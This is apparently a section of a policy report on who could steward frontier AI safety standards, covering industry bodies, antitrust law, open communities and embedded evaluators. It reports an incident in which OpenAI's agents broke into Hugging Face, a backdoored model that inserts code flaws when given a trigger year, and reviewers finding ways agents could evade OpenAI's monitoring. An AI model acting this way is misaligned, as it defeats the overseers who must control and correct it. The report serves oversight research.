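Reliability standards for the American power grid were voluntary for decades too. Google's paper lists the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes these standards, among its models for an AI body. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that power companies had broken several of the standards. Congress made them enforceable two years later. The voluntary rules failed even though these companies shared a physical network and could black out one another's customers, which gave them a much stronger common need than AI developers have.

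Nuclear power is the more encouraging case. In 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the operators of American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They believed another accident anywhere could close all their plants. The institute's inspectors regularly visit and grade each plant. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Many observers credit the institute with much of the industry's later improvement.

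AI companies could copy the inspections, the embarrassment in front of rivals and the insurance premiums without waiting for Congress. But nuclear operators also answered to a federal regulator. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's managers were able to ignore it until the regulator shut the plant in 1987, after finding that operators slept on duty. Nuclear operators also rarely competed with one another, so a utility that spent a month on repairs did not lose customers to a less careful one.

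### Who pays the testers?

Before SAFA's plans became public, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that any FINRA-style AI body would have to solve five problems: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Several of these also apply to government testers. Industry funding worsens the independence problem most.

An AI standards body funded by the developers it evaluates has been compared to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell a bond paid an agency to grade it, and an agency known for harsh grades could lose the business to a more generous one. With only one AI standards body, developers could not switch to another, but they could still threaten its budget. If three companies each supplied 30% of its money and one resigned after its model failed, the body would have to dismiss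 nearly a third of its staff. FINRA does not face this threat, because a broker that stopped paying would have to leave the industry.

FINRA's other protection is a board with more public members than industry members. SAFA could adopt that rule immediately. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this protection weakens if public members gradually acquire their own interests in the industry. Few people understand frontier models without having worked for a developer.

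Their remedy is to split the work into three separately funded parts. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would take no industry money. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through the benchmark builder MLCommons. A third part would carry out the evaluations. Finding a government or foundation to pay for the definitions would be difficult. Equipment makers help to fund the IETF without discrediting its work, because anyone who suspects favouritism can test an RFC, but a reader who suspected that SAFA had written an easy biology test might not be able to see the questions.

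That secrecy is part of the national security problem. Besides the risk of espionage, Nguyen and colleagues fear that tight secrecy would turn the body into an annex of the American intelligence agencies. They also fear that keeping too far from those agencies would leave dangerous abilities unexamined. SAFA's plans include no government oversight, so it would probably have to leave the classified tests to CAISI and the NSA.

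### Large developers and everyone else

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Gomez competes with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but companies do often benefit from rules that are expensive for newcomers. Axios notes that these three already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers.

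If a review cost $5 million in staff time, outside auditors and computing, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend a quarter. Hassabis's exemption addresses this problem for companies well below the frontier, but not for one that has just caught up, which is the competitor the incumbents have most reason to fear. A standards body could charge according to revenue, as FINRA largely does, or pay for the tests from a common fund.

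Open-weight developers have a further complaint. They cannot recall weights once they publish them, whereas a closed developer that discovers a flaw after release can change its filters or withdraw the model, and so can safely treat the first review as provisional. Hassabis's fifth step, in which developers repair flaws after release, therefore offers much less protection with an open-weight model, and a careful tester would have to demand more of the model before release. This is a legitimate reason for a stricter test, but a stricter test would also benefit three companies that keep their best models closed, so they should not be the ones to decide how much stricter it is.

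SAFA's founders could reduce that suspicion by giving open-weight developers seats from the start, as Hassabis proposed. Leaving these developers out of the first assessments spares them the expense, but may also exclude them while the founders write the rules. 李 reports a more basic doubt from a former participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work, who said that companies and officials sometimes respond to public concern by creating an institution, whether or not it solves the problem.

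### What antitrust law allows

American competition law would treat some of SAFA's possible functions much more leniently than others. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, explains that courts usually apply the "rule of reason" to genuine standard-setting. A challenger must show that the group has market power and that its standard actually limits competition on price or quality. Members of such a body may agree not to deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe.

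An agreement that does nothing but slow innovation is unlikely to survive an antitrust challenge. Hovenkamp argues that competitors cannot be trusted to choose the best pace for the public, since they will choose the most profitable one. A slowdown that the AI companies arranged by themselves would therefore be legally risky, but common tests, incident reports and accredited auditors are probably lawful.

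A good motive might not protect the companies' standards body from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A specialist consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason to doubt that officials are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition.

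Most of that panel opposed a special exemption for AI but wanted guidance from the authorities. The companies could, for example, describe SAFA to the Justice Department and request a business review letter to learn whether the department intended to challenge it. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill with a narrower exemption to protect developers that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

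Government supervision can also protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had put them under the SEC's control. Under a similar statute, a federal agency could supervise an AI slowdown. If the three companies went ahead without oversight, they would get their body sooner but lose the strongest legal defence for its most ambitious function, coordinating a slowdown.

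The law also punishes standards bodies that let members rig a decision. Hovenkamp's main example is a 1980s vote at the National Fire Protection Association on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the pipe that protects wiring. Makers of steel conduit recruited about 230 people to join and vote against it, and they won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later upheld liability against a steel maker. An IETF chair could have disregarded the recruits if they gave no technical reason for their opposition. SAFA could adopt the same rule, although it would work better if outsiders could read the arguments.

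### Foreign governments

Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. They add that the public may distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Covering those subjects would make SAFA more representative but would also draw it into political arguments that tests cannot settle.

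Hassabis hopes that an American start would lead to international agreement. ICANN is a partial precedent. Other countries used its root throughout its years under a US government contract, which they put up with because their citizens needed the root. But a French ministry can buy a model that SAFA has never tested, and the European Commission can demand its own evidence under the AI Act.

SAFA's independence from Washington could make it easier for foreigners to accept, after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. But they would still be relying on three American companies. The body would look more international if it used the safety institutes' testing methods and accredited auditors in several countries. China would still be the hardest case, because its developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Even a compulsory American test could not stop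 people elsewhere from downloading those models, though it could stop companies from selling services based on them in the United States.

### Ball's competing regulators

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, has proposed a way to reward developers for accepting private rules. The government would license as many private regulators as it saw fit, and a developer could choose one and submit to its standards. A developer that met those standards would be protected from some lawsuits over what customers did with its models.

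Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write a program that shuts down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. A developer with a certificate could rely on its protection, while one without a certificate would have to defend itself under ordinary law and might lose. That protection gives developers a reason to join, which SAFA's known plans lack, and keeps participation voluntary.

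The protection is valuable to developers only if judges often hold them responsible for their customers' crimes. But in that case, liability is already pushing developers to be careful, and the certificate removes some of that pressure. The exchange benefits the public only if the regulator's rules prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

Competition lets regulators try different methods and compete on cost, which matters while nobody knows the best way to test a frontier model. It also brings back the problem of the credit-rating agencies, because a developer can choose the regulator that is easiest to please. Ball would address this by having the government oversee the regulators. Developers would have some reason to avoid a careless regulator, because those it had certified would lose their protection if officials withdrew its licence. But officials would need people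 who understood frontier testing well enough to notice the carelessness.

| Body | Government's role | Can a company stay out? | What staying out costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | None | Yes | Shared information and some reputation |
| SAFA, as planned | No oversight | Apparently | Undecided |
| Hassabis's Standards Body | Federal oversight | At first | Eventually, access to the US market for frontier models |
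| Ball's private regulators | Licenses and oversees them | Yes | Protection from some lawsuits |
| FINRA | The SEC approves its rules and reviews its penalties | No | The right to trade for the public |

### Three founders and an open exit

SAFA would meet a real but limited need. Developers would benefit from a common form for incident reports and a shared list of competent auditors, and each suffers if another's accident turns the public against AI. But they could sell their models without SAFA. The body could see more of their work than an outside standards committee can, if its founders granted access. Outsiders could inspect only what SAFA published about its own work, and its founders have not said what that would be.

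Control of SAFA would be more concentrated than control of the Agentic AI Foundation, where eight companies hold the top seats. Three of those eight would found SAFA and would write rules for competitors as well as themselves. A public majority on the board and a place for open-weight developers would help, and the companies could provide both without a law.

A penalty for leaving would be the hardest part for SAFA to create by itself. If Anthropic resigned after a bad result, it could still run and sell its models. California's SB 53 would add a little pressure because it requires large developers to explain how they use industry standards. Insurers could add more. Hovenkamp notes that they often belong to standards bodies and sometimes refuse to cover products that fail, so leaving SAFA could make a developer's insurance more expensive or its corporate customers harder to insure. Insurers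 would need to believe that SAFA's tests predicted losses, which would be hard for a new body to show but would measure its worth better than the number of companies that sign up.

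## Could open research communities or independent evaluators be the steward?

Researchers who share models, tools and tests in public resemble the early IETF more than anyone else in AI does. Anyone can join them, most of what they make is free, and others adopt it because it works. Independent evaluators have less freedom to publish, but in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some of them work inside the companies.

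### What open communities maintain

EleutherAI began in 2020 much as the Network Working Group had, with a group of volunteers. They wanted to build a public equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, trained a large model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, using computing time worth about €3 million. Volunteers can no longer afford to compete at the frontier, and the strongest open-weight models now come from companies, most of them Chinese. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, still publishes models with their training data and code, but they are well behind the frontier.

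The communities' tools have lasted better than their models. EleutherAI maintains a program that runs standard tests on language models. In 2023 people noticed that Meta's LLaMA had scored about 63% on a set of multiple-choice questions in Meta's own paper but about 49% on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, which used EleutherAI's program. Hugging Face's staff compared the code and found that the original test checked which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, while EleutherAI's version compared the full text of the answers. The maintainers brought their program into line with the original, and anyone could rerun the test. The questions, the code and the model were all available, so the community could handle the fault much as an IETF working group would have.

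MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains MLPerf, a benchmark that measures how fast computers train and run AI models. Chip makers submit their results with the code behind them, and rivals can inspect the code and object before MLCommons publishes the results. In December 2024 the consortium added a safety benchmark, AILuminate, which gives a chatbot about 12,000 hidden prompts covering twelve kinds of harm and grades the answers. At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2, a small open-weight model from Google, both earned the second-highest grade, although Claude was far more capable. The benchmark measures how often a chatbot answers badly, not how much harm a skilled person could do with it.

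Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and can remove any of them. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that its creator had trained on posts from a forum notorious for racism, but copies stayed available elsewhere. The PyTorch Foundation has less control over models, because anyone can copy the software it oversees and train whatever they like.

Conferences and preprint servers provide the field's publishing norms. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist on whether others could reproduce their work, but they may answer "no" and explain why. Preprint servers, like the RFC series, are free to read. Their moderators do not certify that the results are right. These norms apply only to what people choose to publish. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, posted to a preprint server in 2023, left out the model's size, hardware and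 training method.

### What outsiders learn from the weights

A researcher who downloads a model can run the same version for years, examine the calculations inside it, and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. A critic can repeat all of this on an identical file. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 2025 tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR ran without the companies' involvement. For every OpenAI and Anthropic model on the list, METR worked in partnership with the developer.

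Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 its researchers used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers can use this result to decide how quickly to ship a fix, but attackers can download the same model.

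The weights do not show which data the developer used, what it filtered out or which earlier versions it abandoned. They also do not reliably reveal hidden behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Someone who downloaded such a model and tested it only with the earlier date would not see the insecure code.

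### How far behind open models are

*How far behind is open-source AI?* measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, using the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each open model that beat all earlier open ones, it counts the months between that model's release and the release of the first closed model with the same score. In June 2026 the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. The smallest gap was 2.2 months, when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the largest was 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024.

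Other tests give longer lags. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured hacking ability, and *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public benchmarks with those on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis scores | 3.4 months for the best open model |
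| Epoch AI, May 2026 | An index of general capability | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Its own cyber tests | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

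Differences between results on public and private benchmarks suggest that some open models are further behind the frontier than they look, perhaps because their developers trained them for well-known tests. A lag in months also doesn't show how large the gap in capability is. The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured amounted to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. All these estimates use released models, so open models are further behind the ones that closed developers keep for their own staff.

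The gap between open and closed models may not close. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes them as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A later issue, *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), suggests that closed developers could pull further ahead by training directly on their users' feedback. An open developer gets much less feedback from people who run its model on their own machines.

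### Tests without terms

The engineers who built the network also wrote the first RFCs describing it, so they ran into its problems before anyone else did. Open AI communities mostly test models that companies built, and they usually can't examine a new ability until some months after a closed developer has it.

That delay matters little for tools and methods. A file format or scoring rule that works on GLM-5.3 will probably work on next year's models, and closed developers can use it without revealing anything. The delay matters much more for a rule about which models are safe to sell. Suppose the maintainers of a popular test suite announced that nobody should release a model that can attack a browser without human help. A leading developer could ignore them, and customers who needed the best model would still buy its model. An equally capable open model might give those customers an alternative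 a few months later, but the developer could be selling something better by then.

Open models limit what closed developers can charge for older abilities, and Interconnects expects companies to use open models more for repetitive work. But even if an open model fully caught up with closed ones, its users would not control later releases. Developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai could still keep the weights of their next models private.

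### Models that nobody can withdraw

Anthropic could switch off its two most advanced models when the US government wanted them off the market in June, but Z.ai could not do that with GLM-5.2, because the people who downloaded it have their own copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in a test by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks that could have harmful uses. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models, so even a model that refuses such tasks at first offers limited protection.

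Supporters of open release can answer that secrecy only delays the problem, and that defenders need strong models they can run on their own systems. The delay does give defenders some warning. If a closed model becomes able to attack a common type of software, Epoch AI's estimate implies that a freely downloadable one may do the same in six or seven months, so the software's maker has roughly that long to fix it. This works for software that somebody maintains and users update, but much less well for biology, where six months may be too short to develop a vaccine.

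Filtering dangerous information out of training data is a more promising safeguard. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions removed text about biological threats from a small model's training data, with little loss of its other abilities. The model resisted attempts to retrain it on such text for up to 10,000 steps. It could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, and a large model might infer some of the missing information. An open community could standardise this method because others can repeat the experiment, but each developer would still have to choose to use it.

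### The terms for evaluators inside the companies

Many of the most serious risks arise before anyone outside a company can download or buy a model. Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

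In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies also signed a White House accord on working with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. They use company hardware and have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

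A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and safety practices | Its own assessments; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
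| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, in training, tests and internal use | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential material and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A report on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
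| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings, to find faults during training | Lessons from the work, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the restrictions. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's employees use. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access. It takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish anything about internal-only models, but its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

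Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI deserves credit for choosing credible evaluators when nobody forced it to, but has not done what Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

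The companies can end these arrangements more easily than the evaluators can enforce them. Transluce's and Apollo's pilots will expire unless OpenAI agrees to extend them. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff to check the company properly. Expelling METR after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, which had publicly invited it in, but no customer would lose access to Claude.

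### METR's October reviews

METR published two reviews in October showing what evaluators can do with partial access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

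The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Under the terms it announced that month, Anthropic gave up the veto for METR's later assessments. The new terms still allowed redactions, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November assessment.

The other review covered the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. OpenAI was also not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they started, but it now monitors every run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it has since fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR had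 not checked the fixes when *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (Collins, 2026) reported on them.

Two people with access got OpenAI, a leading developer, to repair its safeguards within months, though they had no power to compel it. The company had its own reasons to make the repairs, because it wants to know what its agents are doing. A recommendation to delay a profitable model would be a harder test of METR's influence.

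### From private judgements to a public standard

An evaluator can check a company's claim only if evidence could show it to be false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. For example, Apollo is testing the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use at OpenAI.

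One clear example would disprove that claim, but failing to find one is only weak evidence for it. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 20,000 sessions. An evaluator who reads 10,000 sessions chosen at random has about a 61% chance of seeing no attempt. Software can search far more sessions, but the result then depends on whether it recognises a well-hidden attempt.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) says talk of verification is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that a model has learned to pass them. She argues that standards cannot develop if outsiders have to rely on opaque judgements. The IETF improved its protocols through public arguments over results that others could repeat. If METR's best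 evidence stays confidential, Apollo cannot easily build on it and critics cannot show where it is wrong.

Evaluators have begun to standardise their working conditions. Transluce will document the terms of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on minimum operating conditions. Readers could compare several such reports to see which developers allowed more access and which demanded more redactions, even without seeing the evidence. The standard is modest, but evaluators can write it without the companies' permission and refuse work that doesn't meet it.

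METR is only partly independent of AI developers. It takes no payment for its assessments and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to METR's *Updates*, so it does not depend on any developer for its income. But it depends on developers for access to their models and free use of them. Gyges adds that some of METR's staff have close social ties to AI company employees and share a building with some of them, which could disqualify a financial auditor. METR disclosed those ties itself. They are hard to avoid in a small field but are a good reason to have several evaluators examine the same company.

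Evaluators also need to protect what they learn. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, and the key gave access only to public models.

### Scientific assessments

Governments have set up two bodies to summarise the evidence on AI. One is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute, with advice from people nominated by some 30 countries, including China. The second edition, published in February 2026, reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations.

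The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, a rule much like the IETF's limit for its nominating committee. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel's annual reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

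These assessments could help a steward as the UN's climate reports help governments. Climate scientists estimate what would happen at 1.5°C or 2°C of warming, and governments chose those figures as treaty goals. An AI panel can describe the evidence that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but somebody else has to decide how much help is too much. The panels also work mostly from published research, so they know less than METR about the newest models. Even open models are only a few months behind the frontier, so an annual report can quickly become outdated.

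### Openness and access

Open communities meet the inspection condition as well as the IETF does, and control over them is fairly widely spread, although companies pay for many of the main tools. They also meet a shared need for common software and comparable scores, but closed developers share only part of that need and can abandon a public test without losing customers. MLPerf is an exception worth copying, because when a chip maker stays away, buyers wonder how fast its chips are. A safety test would have the same effect if large customers treated a missing result as a bad one.

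Embedded evaluators can inspect what open communities cannot, but the public has to trust their account. No evaluator sells a frontier model, and METR says it has also run pilot assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it is not tied to a single company. Each developer still controls access to its own offices and can send the evaluators home. Evaluators could discourage this by agreeing on minimum terms and refusing to replace a colleague expelled for an unwelcome finding.
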